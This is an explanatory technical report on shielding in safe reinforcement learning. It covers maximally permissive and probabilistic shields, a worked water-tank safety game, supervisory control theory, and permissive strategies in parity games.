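# Maximally permissive and probabilistic shields in safe reinforcement learning

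## What a shield does and what permissiveness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns which actions earn the most reward. Trial and error is a serious problem for a delivery drone or a car, which must not try certain actions even once. Subtracting reward for a crash helps only partly, because an agent that learns from penalties alone has to crash to receive one, and even after training nothing guarantees that it will never crash again.

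A shield is a program that restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that its behaviour meets a formal safety requirement, both during and after training. Its designer computes it from a model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, distinguishes shielding from two other approaches to safe reinforcement learning, which reshape the reward or add a separate penalty for the agent to keep low. A shield blocks unsafe actions directly, and its safety guarantee is formally proved.

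A shield that forbids too much prevents the agent from exploring, and an agent that cannot explore may never learn the task. Permissiveness is how much a shield allows. The difficulty is making a shield highly permissive while keeping its safety guarantee.

### Risk in a three-state model

Most shields start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. It may choose at random and may use everything that has happened so far. The designer marks some states as bad, such as a collision, and sets a risk limit p. A policy is safe if the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the starting state under that policy is at most p.

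Two quantities do most of the work. V_min(s) is the smallest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. Q_min(s,a) is the same probability when the agent first takes action a and then behaves as safely as it can. With P(s,a,s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, they satisfy

Q_min(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s′) · V_min(s′), summing over all next states s′,

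V_min(s) = the smallest Q_min(s,a) over the available actions a,

with V_min equal to 1 in every bad state. If these equations have several solutions, V_min is the smallest.

Take a drone hovering in front of a narrow gap between two buildings. Call that state s; the other two states are "delivered" and "crashed", and both end the flight. Flying around the buildings delivers the package with probability 0.98 and crashes the drone with probability 0.02. Flying through the gap delivers it with probability 0.4 and crashes it with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.5 the wind pushes the drone back to s. So

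Q_min(s, around) = 0.02 · 1 + 0.98 · 0 = 0.02,

Q_min(s, through) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 + 0.5 · V_min(s).

Going around is the safest plan, hence V_min(s) = 0.02 and Q_min(s, through) = 0.11.

That 0.11 assumes that a drone pushed back by the wind then goes around. If it instead keeps flying at the gap until it crashes or gets through, its crash probability r satisfies r = 0.1 + 0.5r, so r = 0.2, nearly twice as much. Much of the trouble with probabilistic shields comes from this difference between the risk of an action followed by caution and the risk of that action followed by what the agent actually does.

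Many shields count only bad states reached within some number of steps h, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. They do this because, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, a mishap with a tiny chance at every step will eventually happen given unlimited time, so a limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state becomes almost as strict as forbidding all risk. The equations have the same form, except that the right-hand side has one fewer step remaining, and solving them takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and h.

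### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it decides. In the simplest version, the list at state s contains every action a with Q_min(s,a) ≤ p. The drone may pick either route if p = 0.15, but only "around" if p = 0.05. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) implements this version in a software library.

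A post-shield acts after the agent chooses an action. It allows that action if it passes the same test, and otherwise replaces it. The designer can make the replacement a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. The last option disturbs the learned behaviour least.

Sometimes no action meets the safety requirement. With p = 0.01, both of the drone's routes are too risky, so strictly speaking no shield exists for that requirement. The practical remedy is to relax it. A running agent can also end up in such a state by bad luck, so a shield needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer allow only the least risky actions in such states, but a designer could prescribe an emergency landing instead.

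The choice between the two designs matters mostly for learning. A pre-shield is easy to attach to algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and some common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can disrupt learning because the agent picks one action and observes the consequences of another. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. The two designs are nearly interchangeable in terms of permissiveness. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices it would leave unchanged, and turn a pre-shield into a post-shield by replacing every unlisted choice with one restricted to the safest actions.

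The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" are not quite standard. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), by Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, a "pre-shield" is already in place when learning starts, and a "post-shield" is added only after learning ends. In this report, the terms describe whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses each action.

### What the designer has to supply

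The equations for V_min and Q_min do not include the reward. A designer can therefore compute a shield without knowing what task the agent will learn, and can leave out of the model everything that doesn't affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not hit buildings, whose model can omit the temperature and the delivery address. The reduced model is often far smaller than the full environment, so computing a shield can be feasible even when computing the best policy directly is not. At runtime, the system must map the agent's observations to states of the reduced model. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user writes a short function to do this.

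The safety-relevant part of the model must be correct. If the model fails to mark a dangerous state as bad, the shield will let the agent enter it. A shield also can't correct perception errors, such as a camera mistaking a wall for open sky. All the guarantees discussed below apply to the model.

### Two demands

A shield should make every agent safe, and it should leave an agent alone if that agent is safe already. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, called these demands correctness and minimum interference. Heck and colleagues state them for whole policies, which makes them precise enough to prove things about. Write T(π) for the policy that results when a shield supervises policy π. The shield allows π if T(π) = π, in other words if it never changes anything π does. The demands are then:

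- T(π) is safe for every policy π.
- T(π) = π for every safe policy π.

A shield that meets the second demand is maximally permissive. One that meets both allows exactly the safe policies, no more and no fewer.

In the drone example, a reasonable-looking shield can easily fail one of the two demands. Let p = 0.15. A simple rule that allows any action with Q_min(s,a) ≤ p permits the gap every time, because 0.11 is below the limit. It therefore permits the stubborn drone, whose risk is 0.2, and fails the first demand. Closing the gap altogether restores safety, but it also blocks a drone that tries the gap once and then goes around, whose risk is only 0.11, so it fails the second demand. A shield with memory can permit one attempt and refuse the next. This meets both demands, at least for policies that do not choose at random, because two attempts followed by the detour carry a risk of 0.1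 + 0.5 · 0.11 = 0.155, just over the limit.

The simple rule can be too strict for random policies. With p = 0.05 it removes the gap from the list, yet a drone that takes the gap with probability 1/4 each time it is at s has a total risk of about 0.046 and is safe. To identify this policy as safe, a shield needs the agent's probability of choosing each action, not just the action chosen. Heck and colleagues define their shields this way.

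Enough memory and information always reconcile the two demands when p = 0, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every p strictly between 0 and 1 there are MDPs in which no shield meets both. Könighofer and colleagues favour freedom, so they prefer the simple rule, though they acknowledge that a shielded agent can exceed the limit by repeatedly taking an acceptable risk. They object that shields with memory are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count past risks even when nothing went wrong. That is a fair description, but any limit on total risk has to count past risks, because a risk the agent survived still adds to the probability, seen from the start, that it would crash.

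### Measuring permissiveness

The strictest way to compare how much two shields allow is by their sets of allowed policies. Shield A is more permissive than shield B if it allows every policy that B allows and some others. The term "maximally permissive" is based on this comparison, which needs no arbitrary weights. However, many pairs of shields can't be ranked this way, because each allows a policy that the other blocks. The same problem arises with strategies for games on graphs, where a most permissive winning strategy may not exist. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) therefore uses a numerical measure of permissiveness. Each blocked move incurs a penalty, and a lower penalty means a more permissive strategy.

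Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, extend penalties for blocked actions to probabilistic models. The penalties apply to multi-strategies, which allow a set of actions at each state. The static penalty is the sum over all states of the model, whether or not the agent reaches them. The dynamic penalty is the largest expected sum along a run under any permitted behaviour, so a blocked action counts for little in a state the agent rarely visits. Dräger and colleagues warn that the totals are for comparing multi-strategies and need not mean anything on their own.

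Experiments often report something simpler, the share of an agent's choices that the shield lets through.

These measures can rank the same two shields differently. Suppose every run starts in state x and later passes once through state y with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does. Shield A blocks one action at x, shield B blocks three actions at y, and each blocked action carries a penalty of 1.

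| Measure | Shield A | Shield B | More permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of allowed policies | blocks some that B allows | blocks some that A allows | neither |
| Static penalty | 1 | 3 | A |
| Dynamic penalty | 1 | 0.1 · 3 = 0.3 | B |
| Share of choices allowed | varies | varies | depends on the agent |

The last row matters in practice. Heck and colleagues ran the same shield, which permits only the safest actions, with three agents in a simulated drone delivery. It allowed 16% of the choices made by a greedy agent that ignored safety, 76% of those made by a random agent, and 99% of those made by an agent trained to be cautious. The set of allowed policies was identical in all three cases. A high share may therefore mean that the shield is permissive or only that the agent is cautious, so the figure is useful only for comparing shields with the same agent.

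### Where needless blocking comes from

A shield is meant to block some actions. A block is needless if the agent could have taken the action and still stayed within a risk limit its designers would accept. Needless blocking has three main sources.

One way a shield can be too restrictive is by refusing all risk. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package between buildings in a grid world where the wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. They compared no shield with shields that limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits meant fewer crashes, but the agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a limit of 0. They still flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls, while the zero-risk shield forced a long detour. This result comes from one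 small grid, and a strict shield does not always reduce reward. In a companion test, where a second drone tried to collide with the first, an agent with a zero-risk shield reached a similar reward to the unshielded agent in a fraction of the training time, because dodging was the hard part of the task and the shield handled it.

A shield can also be too restrictive because the model is not fully known. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action whose risk, estimated from the data, lies between 10% and 30%. If the limit is 20%, a shield that assumes the worst blocks the action, even though the true risk may be 12%. More data would settle the matter, but the agent collects data by acting, and an overly cautious shield can block the actions that would provide the evidence for loosening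 it.

The remaining source is coarse grouping. Position and speed take infinitely many values, so designers often divide them into a grid and treat each cell as a single state. The method in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool for computing such shields, starts by accepting a cell only if all of it is safe. If a drone may fly up to 3.2 metres from its base and the cells are one metre wide, the method rejects the whole cell from 3 to 4 metres, including the 20 centimetres that are safe. Smaller cells exclude less of the safe region, but halving their width in each of four dimensions multiplies their number by sixteen. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) therefore treats cell size as decisive for whether the method works at all, and looks for coordinates in which a coarse grid fits the problem better.

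## A water-tank shield that blocks only what it must

When the risk limit p is 0, a shield can be both safe and maximally permissive. Alshiekh and colleagues published the standard construction in 2018, with a hot-water tank as their running example. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, so a learning agent has to find out which levels use the least energy. The agent controls only the inflow valve.

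The tank holds 100 litres. The valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and the agent cannot influence how much. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, the agent must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

### From written rules to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation G means "at every moment" and X means "one second later". The rule that a newly opened valve must stay open becomes

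G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

Under one of the tank's rules, if the valve is closed now and open a second later, it must also be open two and three seconds from now. All the tank's rules are safety rules: every violation shows up after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety rule. Known algorithms translate safety rules into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state in response to what happens and enters an error state as soon as something breaks a rule.

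The automaton for the tank's rules needs six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or long enough to switch again. Switching too early leads to the error state. So does a water level below 1 litre or above 99, because the automaton keeps a litre of margin at each end.

A second automaton, the abstraction of the environment, describes how the water level can change. It has 100 states, one for each litre, and its transitions cover every change that the flow limits permit. It contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater. It may include changes that never happen in the real tank, but it must include every change that does.

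Pairing the 6 valve histories with the 100 levels gives 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues add one error state and one "paradise" state, for 602 states in total. The paradise state stands for everything the abstraction rules out, such as the level jumping by ten litres in a second. Reaching it counts as a win for the agent, because the agent only has to be safe in environments that match the abstraction. Once the shield enters the paradise state at runtime, it allows every action from then on, so a designer would be wise to attach an alarm to that state.

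The result is a safety game, a two-player game on a graph. Each second, the agent chooses to open or close the valve, and an opponent representing the environment chooses any change in water level that the abstraction permits. The agent wins if the game never reaches the error state.

### Removing the states that are already lost

To avoid the error state, the shield must look ahead. Suppose the level is between 3 and 4 litres and the valve is open and free to switch. Closing the valve breaks no rule immediately, but it must then stay closed for three seconds. Up to 3 litres can drain away in that time, so the level may fall below the 1-litre limit before the agent can open the valve again. The shield must therefore block the closing action, because blocking later actions can't prevent this once the valve is closed.

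An algorithm finds all such cases by elimination:

1. Let W contain every state that is not bad.
2. Remove a state from W if, for every action available there, the opponent has a reply that leads outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass removes nothing.

The states that remain form the winning region W. In each of them, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W. The algorithm stops because there are finitely many states and every pass except the last removes at least one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents the same computation as a backward search through the graph. The search starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds states from which the opponent can force a visit to one already in the set. It takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

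A small tank illustrates the algorithm. Its level is a whole number of litres, with levels 1 to 8 safe and all others bad. Each second, an open valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1. The three-second rule still applies. The eight safe levels and six valve histories give 48 states that are not bad.

The first pass checks states in which the valve cannot yet switch, since the agent has no choice there. If the valve must stay open and the level is 7 or 8, the tank may overflow within a second. This removes four states, because the valve may have one or two seconds left to wait at each level. If the valve must stay closed and the level is 1, the tank may run dry, which removes two more. When the valve is free to switch, at least one of the two actions is harmless for now, so all of those states stay.

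The second pass removes three more states, which can lead into the ones just removed. If the valve has been open for one second at level 5 or 6, the water may rise to level 7 or 8 with a second still to wait. If the valve has been closed for one second at level 2, the water may fall to level 1 with a second still to wait. The third pass removes nothing, and 39 states remain.

While the valve is locked, the only available action is to keep its setting. Where it is free, the shield allows the following.

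| Level | Valve closed and free to switch | Valve open and free to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open |
| 2 | open or close | open |
| 3 | close | open |
| 4 | close | open or close |
| 5 | close | open or close |
| 6 | close | open or close |
| 7 | close | close |
| 8 | close | close |

The table blocks 12 of the 32 possible choices. Six of them could cause an overflow or an empty tank within one second. The other six are harmless at first and dangerous only because of the three-second rule, so a shield that checked just one second ahead would allow them.

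The full-size tank follows the same pattern. The agent may close the valve only at level 4 or higher, because 4 − 3 · 1 = 1, and may open it only at level 93 or lower, because 93 + 3 · 2 = 99. Alshiekh and colleagues report these two thresholds for their shield.

With these flow rates, a shield exists only if the tank has at least seven safe levels. If the safe levels run only from 1 to 6, there is no safe action when the valve is closed at level 1, because keeping it closed may empty the tank and opening it may overfill the tank. The algorithm removes that state, then the states that can lead to it, and continues until W is empty.

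### Why every block is necessary

The safety half of the proof starts from the fact that every state in W has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in W, since otherwise the algorithm would have kept removing states. So the shield always allows at least one action, and every action it allows keeps the agent in W. No state in W is bad, so a run that starts in W never reaches a bad state.

The shield is permissive because the agent cannot guarantee safety from any removed state. From a state removed in the first pass, the opponent can reach a bad state in one step whatever the agent does. From a state removed in the second pass, the opponent can reach either a bad state or a first-pass state in one step, and so on for later passes. An action that might lead outside W therefore lets the opponent force a failure, whatever the agent does later. With p = 0, any policy that takes such an action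 is unsafe, so the shield never changes what a safe policy does. This also holds for policies that choose at random or remember the past.

In the notation of Markov decision processes, if every outcome in the game has positive probability, W is the set of states with V_min(s) = 0, and the shield allows action a when Q_min(s,a) = 0. This is the simple rule from the drone example with p set to 0. Repeating allowed actions broke the limit at p = 0.15, but it can't here because any number of zero risks adds up to zero. So the shield needs no memory beyond the current state, as long as the state includes how long the valve has kept its setting.

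*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, proves that a post-shield built from the maximally permissive strategy also intervenes only when it must, whichever safe strategy supplies the replacement actions.

Whether the shield must block an action depends on the abstraction, however. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, some environment consistent with both the abstraction and everything observed so far would make that action dangerous. They construct this environment by giving equal probability to every outcome the abstraction allows. The actual environment may be milder. If the real outflow never drops below half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres raises the level to at most 94 + 3 · 1.5 = 98.5, so the block at 94 is unnecessary. The shield will still block the action unless someone adds this minimum outflow to the abstraction.

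Full permissiveness keeps the best safe policy available to the agent. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, used this fact before shields entered reinforcement learning. They first computed the maximally permissive strategy of a safety game and then let an agent learn within it. In their test, one robot had to avoid another on a square grid and received a reward of 1 whenever the two stood diagonally next to each other, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values converged to 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. These are the highest values possible when the nearest diagonal position is 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps away, so the safety restriction did not reduce the reward the agent could obtain. Computing the strategy took 0.1 seconds on a 3-by-3 grid and 300 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid.

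### The supervisor of Ramadge and Wonham

The idea of restricting a system as little as possible predates shields. It comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in the early 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks. In this theory, a supervisor watches the sequence of events a system produces and can disable some kinds of event, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield acts as such a supervisor, with the learning agent as the system whose actions it disables.

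Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that the theory had to require permissiveness because a supervisor could often meet its specification trivially by disabling everything it could. They also recall that one anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the main paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), was accepted only by the third journal it was sent to. That paper reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest "controllable" set of event sequences within the legal ones.

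A set of sequences is controllable if events that the supervisor cannot disable never lead out of it. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, explain that a largest controllable set always exists because any union of controllable sets is also controllable. They call the supervisor that enforces this largest set "minimally restrictive". The tank's shield can likewise safely combine all the winning strategies into one because they all stay inside W. Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm also works by repeated removal, and it finishes in at most m · n rounds if the system has m states and the specification has n.

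Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway can be used by only one of the animals, and the supervisor can lock every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The resulting supervisor gives them as much freedom as these conditions permit. When both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor locks the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor locks the cat in and restricts the mouse to the three rooms from which it can get back.

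Wonham and colleagues explain that when a supervisor cannot see every event, the union of two acceptable behaviours may no longer be acceptable, so there may be no unique most permissive supervisor. The size of the combined model is another obstacle. Its number of states is the product of its parts' state counts, so ten machines with five states each give about ten million states.

### What the shield did to learning

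Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five tasks in the published paper, and on a sixth, the Atari game Seaquest, in a longer 2017 version. Most of the agents used some form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and improves the estimates after every step.

| Task | Learning method | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
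| Robot visiting regions in order, 9-by-9 grid | Q-learning with a table | about 2 s | faster learning, no negative rewards |
| Robot with a moving obstacle, 15-by-9 grid | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 s | best path found in one of four shielded settings |
| Car driving around a block | deep Q-network | 2 s | faster learning, no crashes |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | under 1 s | same best policy, reached much sooner |
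| Pac-Man-like maze, 18 by 5 | approximate Q-learning | under 7 s | maze cleared from the first episode |
| Seaquest | deep Q-network | not reported | score unchanged, no rule broken |

The car moved 3 pixels per step on a 480-by-480-pixel map, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees at a time, and lost reward for hitting a wall. With this penalty but no shield, it improved over roughly 150 attempts but was still crashing at the end. A large penalty did not replace a shield either. In the 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the reward that the other agents did.

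The shielded agents learned faster partly because they did not waste attempts on crashes. They also learned from rejected actions. An agent could submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The agent then updated its estimates for any rejected actions as well as for the one executed, so a list of three allowed up to four updates in a single step. Some of the speed-up in the grid tests may therefore come from these extra updates rather than from safer exploration, and the experiments do not separate the two.

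Results also depended on how the agent learned from rejected actions. It could either penalize a rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. In the grid with the moving obstacle, the robot found the best path only with a list of three actions and no penalties. Otherwise it learned a worse route, even though the shield allowed the best one. So maximal permissiveness keeps the best safe policy available, but it doesn't ensure that a given learning method will find it.

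If the shield always picks its replacements by the same fixed rule, the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that provably finds the best policy in such processes also does so here. The agent generally has to see the shield's state too, which in the tank includes how long the valve has kept its setting. The shield must stay in place after training because the agent may still choose unsafe actions, even if it was penalized for them. If it instead received credit for the actions the shield replaced, it has no reason to stop choosing unsafe ones.

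The evidence for faster learning is encouraging but limited to learning curves on small tasks, and Alshiekh and colleagues do not report how many runs each curve represents. The absence of violations is better supported, because it follows from the proof wherever the abstraction is correct.

### When every action carries some risk

The construction depends on some actions having no risk at all. Suppose the tank's valve fails to respond to one command in a million and stays as it was. The abstraction must include this possibility, so the opponent can now make the valve fail every second. The valve can then stay closed until the tank is empty, or open until the tank overflows. The algorithm therefore removes every state, and no shield exists.

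This happens no matter how unlikely the failure is. Suppose the 100-litre tank is half full, the valve is open and the agent is trying to close it. The tank can overflow within the next 25 seconds only if the valve fails to respond to 25 commands in a row. If its failures are independent, the probability of this is at most 10⁻¹⁵⁰. But the game represents only which outcomes are possible, so it treats this sequence the same as a certain overflow.

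In other cases a shield exists but is useless. If the drone from the earlier example had a third action, landing on the spot, that carried no risk, then a maximally permissive shield would exist for p = 0, but it would allow only landing. It would have to block the other two actions to keep the risk at zero, so the drone would never deliver a package.

A designer can leave rare failures out of the model, which makes a shield possible again, but its guarantee then no longer covers those failures. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is too optimistic for sensors and actuators that occasionally fail, and that assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. The designer can instead put the probabilities back into the model and accept a limit p above 0.

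## Why some goals have no most permissive strategy

A requirement that something good must eventually happen can rule out a maximally permissive shield, even when the model has no randomness.

The smallest example has two states, a dock and a customer. A robot starts at the dock. At each step it can wait, which keeps it at the dock, or go, which takes it to the customer, where it stays. It must eventually reach the customer.

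Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a package, and at each step it can wait or go. A strategy that waits five times and then goes meets this requirement, and so does one that waits a million times. A rule that allows all such strategies has to allow another wait after any number of waits, so it also allows the robot to wait forever and never deliver the package. A rule that guarantees delivery must therefore forbid waiting at some point, say after N waits. But a rule that forbids it after N + 1 waits also guarantees delivery and is more permissive. Since any rule that guarantees delivery can be loosened in this way, none is the most permissive.

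The water tank did not have this problem because every violation of a safety rule happens at a definite moment, and the shield can block the action that makes the violation unavoidable. A robot that waits forever never delivers, but there is no definite moment at which it fails, because it can still deliver after any finite number of waits.

Wen and colleagues use a two-state game of this kind to show that adding rewards can also leave no best strategy among those that reach the goal. Suppose the robot earns 10 for every action it takes at the dock and nothing afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Waiting n times and then going earns 100 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹), which is about 47 for n = 5 and 89 for n = 20. Each extra wait adds a little, and only a robot that never delivers earns the full 100.

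*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that a most permissive winning strategy exists only in games that are essentially safety games. Suppose an infinite path violates the requirement, for example by waiting forever, but never leaves the states from which the controller can still win. For each finite beginning of that path, some winning strategy follows it that far and then switches to a sure way of winning. A most permissive strategy would have to include all of these strategies, so it would allow every beginning of the path and therefore the whole losing path.

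### Parity games

Bernet and colleagues state their results for parity games, a general form for requirements on infinite runs. Two players move along a graph as in a safety game, but each state has a whole number called its priority. The controller wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some papers use the largest instead.)

A designer can require a robot to return to its charger again and again by giving the charger priority 0 and every other state priority 1. Giving a ramp priority 1 and every other state priority 2 requires the robot to eventually stop using the ramp. In the dock example, the dock has priority 1 and the customer has priority 0. Any requirement in linear temporal logic, the notation used for the tank, can be translated into a parity game, though the game may need extra states.

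Wherever the controller can win a parity game, it can win with a memoryless strategy, one that looks only at the current state. Bernet and colleagues build their substitute for a most permissive strategy on this fact.

### Including every memoryless strategy

Bernet and colleagues call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every behavior that any memoryless winning strategy allows. Such a strategy always exists, but it may need memory.

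For example, a robot moves between three rooms. From A it can go to B or C, from C only to B, and from B it can return to A or stay. It must enter C only finitely often, so it must not circle through A, C and B forever. Either of two memoryless rules prevents this: never go from A to C, or never go from B to A. A most permissive strategy would have to include the behaviour allowed by both rules, but a memoryless strategy that blocks neither move allows the robot to circle forever. A strategy with memory can allow one visit to C and then block the move from A to C. Another can allow five visits, and any such limit can be raised, so no strategy is the most permissive.

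Bernet and colleagues find a permissive strategy by adding counters to the game. In a slightly simplified version, each odd priority has a counter that records how often the run has met that priority since it last met a smaller one. The limit for each counter is the number of states with that priority. A run that exceeds the limit must have met one of those states twice with no smaller priority in between. A memoryless strategy that allowed this loop would allow it forever and lose, so no memoryless winning strategy lets a run exceed the limit. Treating an exceeded limit as a bad state gives a safety game, which has a most permissive strategy. In the three-room example, only C has an odd priority, so the construction allows one visit to C.

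The safety game can be exponentially larger than the original game, but the algorithm does not need to construct it explicitly. With n states and d priorities, the algorithm's running time grows as n^(d/2+1), which matched the best bound known in 2002 for just finding the states from which the controller can win.

The dock example shows a weakness of this definition. The only memoryless strategy that delivers is to go at once, so the construction forbids all waiting, yet the result still counts as permissive. Bernet and colleagues note that their method can be extended to include every strategy with M memory states, which would allow at least M − 1 waits. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) extends permissiveness to Muller games, where the winner depends on the exact set of states visited infinitely often and winning can require memory. The safety game it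 constructs can have up to (n!)³ states.

### Charging for blocked moves

Bouyer and colleagues instead rank multi-strategies by their penalties for blocked moves, where each move has its own weight. If b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on are the amounts paid at successive steps, the mean penalty of a run is the long-run average

lim sup (b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ₋₁) / n, as n grows.

The lim sup is the highest level to which the average keeps returning, and it differs from the ordinary limit only if the average never settles. A run that violates the requirement has an infinite penalty. The penalty of a multi-strategy is the highest penalty (strictly, the supremum) among the runs it allows.

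Suppose the robot returns to the dock one step after each delivery and must keep delivering forever. Blocking "wait" carries a penalty of 2. If a multi-strategy allows m waits per visit, the penalty is highest when the robot uses all of them. Each round then takes m + 2 steps and adds 2 to the penalty.

| Waits allowed per visit | Mean penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 8 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| 98 | 2/100 = 0.02 |
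| one more after each delivery | 0 |

The rule in the last row is optimal, although it needs unlimited memory to count the deliveries. Bouyer and colleagues prove that an optimal multi-strategy always exists under this penalty, partly because the penalty ignores some differences between rules. Allowing two more waits after each delivery also has a mean penalty of 0, and so does every rule for the original one-way trip, including "never wait", because a single blocked move adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

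To compute the lowest penalty, Bouyer and colleagues let the controller choose a set of moves to allow and incur a penalty for blocking the rest. An opponent then picks the worst allowed move. A state with k moves has 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets, but only k of them matter, because the opponent always picks the worst move left. The controller should therefore block moves in order of value, starting with the lowest. The running time is at most proportional to |Q|^(d+3) · |E| · W, for |Q| states, |E| moves, d priorities and a largest weight of W. Deciding whether some multi-strategy stays within a given penalty is in both NP and coNP, so a "yes" and a "no" each have a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

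### Strategy templates

The impossibility proof covers only rules that specify which moves are allowed after each finite history, not conditions on the whole infinite run. For the robot that keeps delivering, the condition "if the robot is at the dock infinitely often, it chooses to go infinitely often" describes exactly the winning strategies, no matter how long the robot waits each time.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, build strategy templates from three kinds of condition on the controller's moves:

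- The controller never takes an unsafe move.
- It takes a co-live move only finitely often.
- If it visits the starting states of a live group of moves infinitely often, it takes some move from that group infinitely often.

In a safety game, the template needs only the unsafe moves, and it is the same as the maximally permissive strategy from the water-tank section. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, also from 2023, adds live groups that apply only if the run visits a given set of states infinitely often.

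Templates for other goals can miss winning strategies. Suppose a robot must keep visiting room D. From A it can go straight to D or into B, where the environment either lets it through to D or sends it back to A. The template requires the robot to take the direct route infinitely often if it is in A infinitely often. But the robot could also try B first and go direct only after being sent back. This strategy always works, but it violates the template if the environment lets the robot through every time, because the robot then never takes the direct route. According to Anand and colleagues, an earlier kind of template captures all winning strategies but is more complicated and takes more computation.

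Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as solving the parity game with Zielonka's algorithm, a standard method. A single strategy is easy to extract from the template by deleting the unsafe and co-live moves and then cycling through the remaining moves. If a move in a live group becomes unavailable, another move in the group can often replace it without a new computation.

Designers can also add goals later by combining templates. Two templates may conflict, for instance if one requires a move to be made infinitely often and the other allows it only finitely often. The algorithm then recomputes with the added requirement that the run stop visiting the state where they conflict. It can therefore miss states from which all the goals are achievable, but it found every such state in all 1,400 benchmark games. When goals were added one at a time, it was also much faster than a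 leading solver as the number of goals grew.

### Learning inside a permissive strategy

An agent that learns within a permissive strategy, as in the work of Wen and colleagues, always meets the requirement, but the guarantee on its reward depends on the requirement. For safety rules that relate only the current state to the next, finding the maximally permissive strategy takes little computation. Under the usual conditions for this type of learning, the learned strategy then converges to one with the highest worst-case discounted reward of any winning strategy, where the worst case is an environment that tries to minimise the reward.

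For goals beyond safety, an agent that follows a permissive strategy still meets the goal but may lose reward, because the strategy leaves out some ways of winning. Wen and colleagues measured this loss in the game where one robot earns rewards for standing diagonally next to another, adding the goal of visiting either of two corners again and again. On a 3-by-3 grid, they compared a memoryless permissive strategy with strategies that turn the goal into a safety rule by counting the moves since the last corner visit and forcing a new visit before the count reaches a limit.

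| Strategy | Highest learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 5.74 | 9.9 s |
| Counter limit 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 s |
| Counter limit 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 s |
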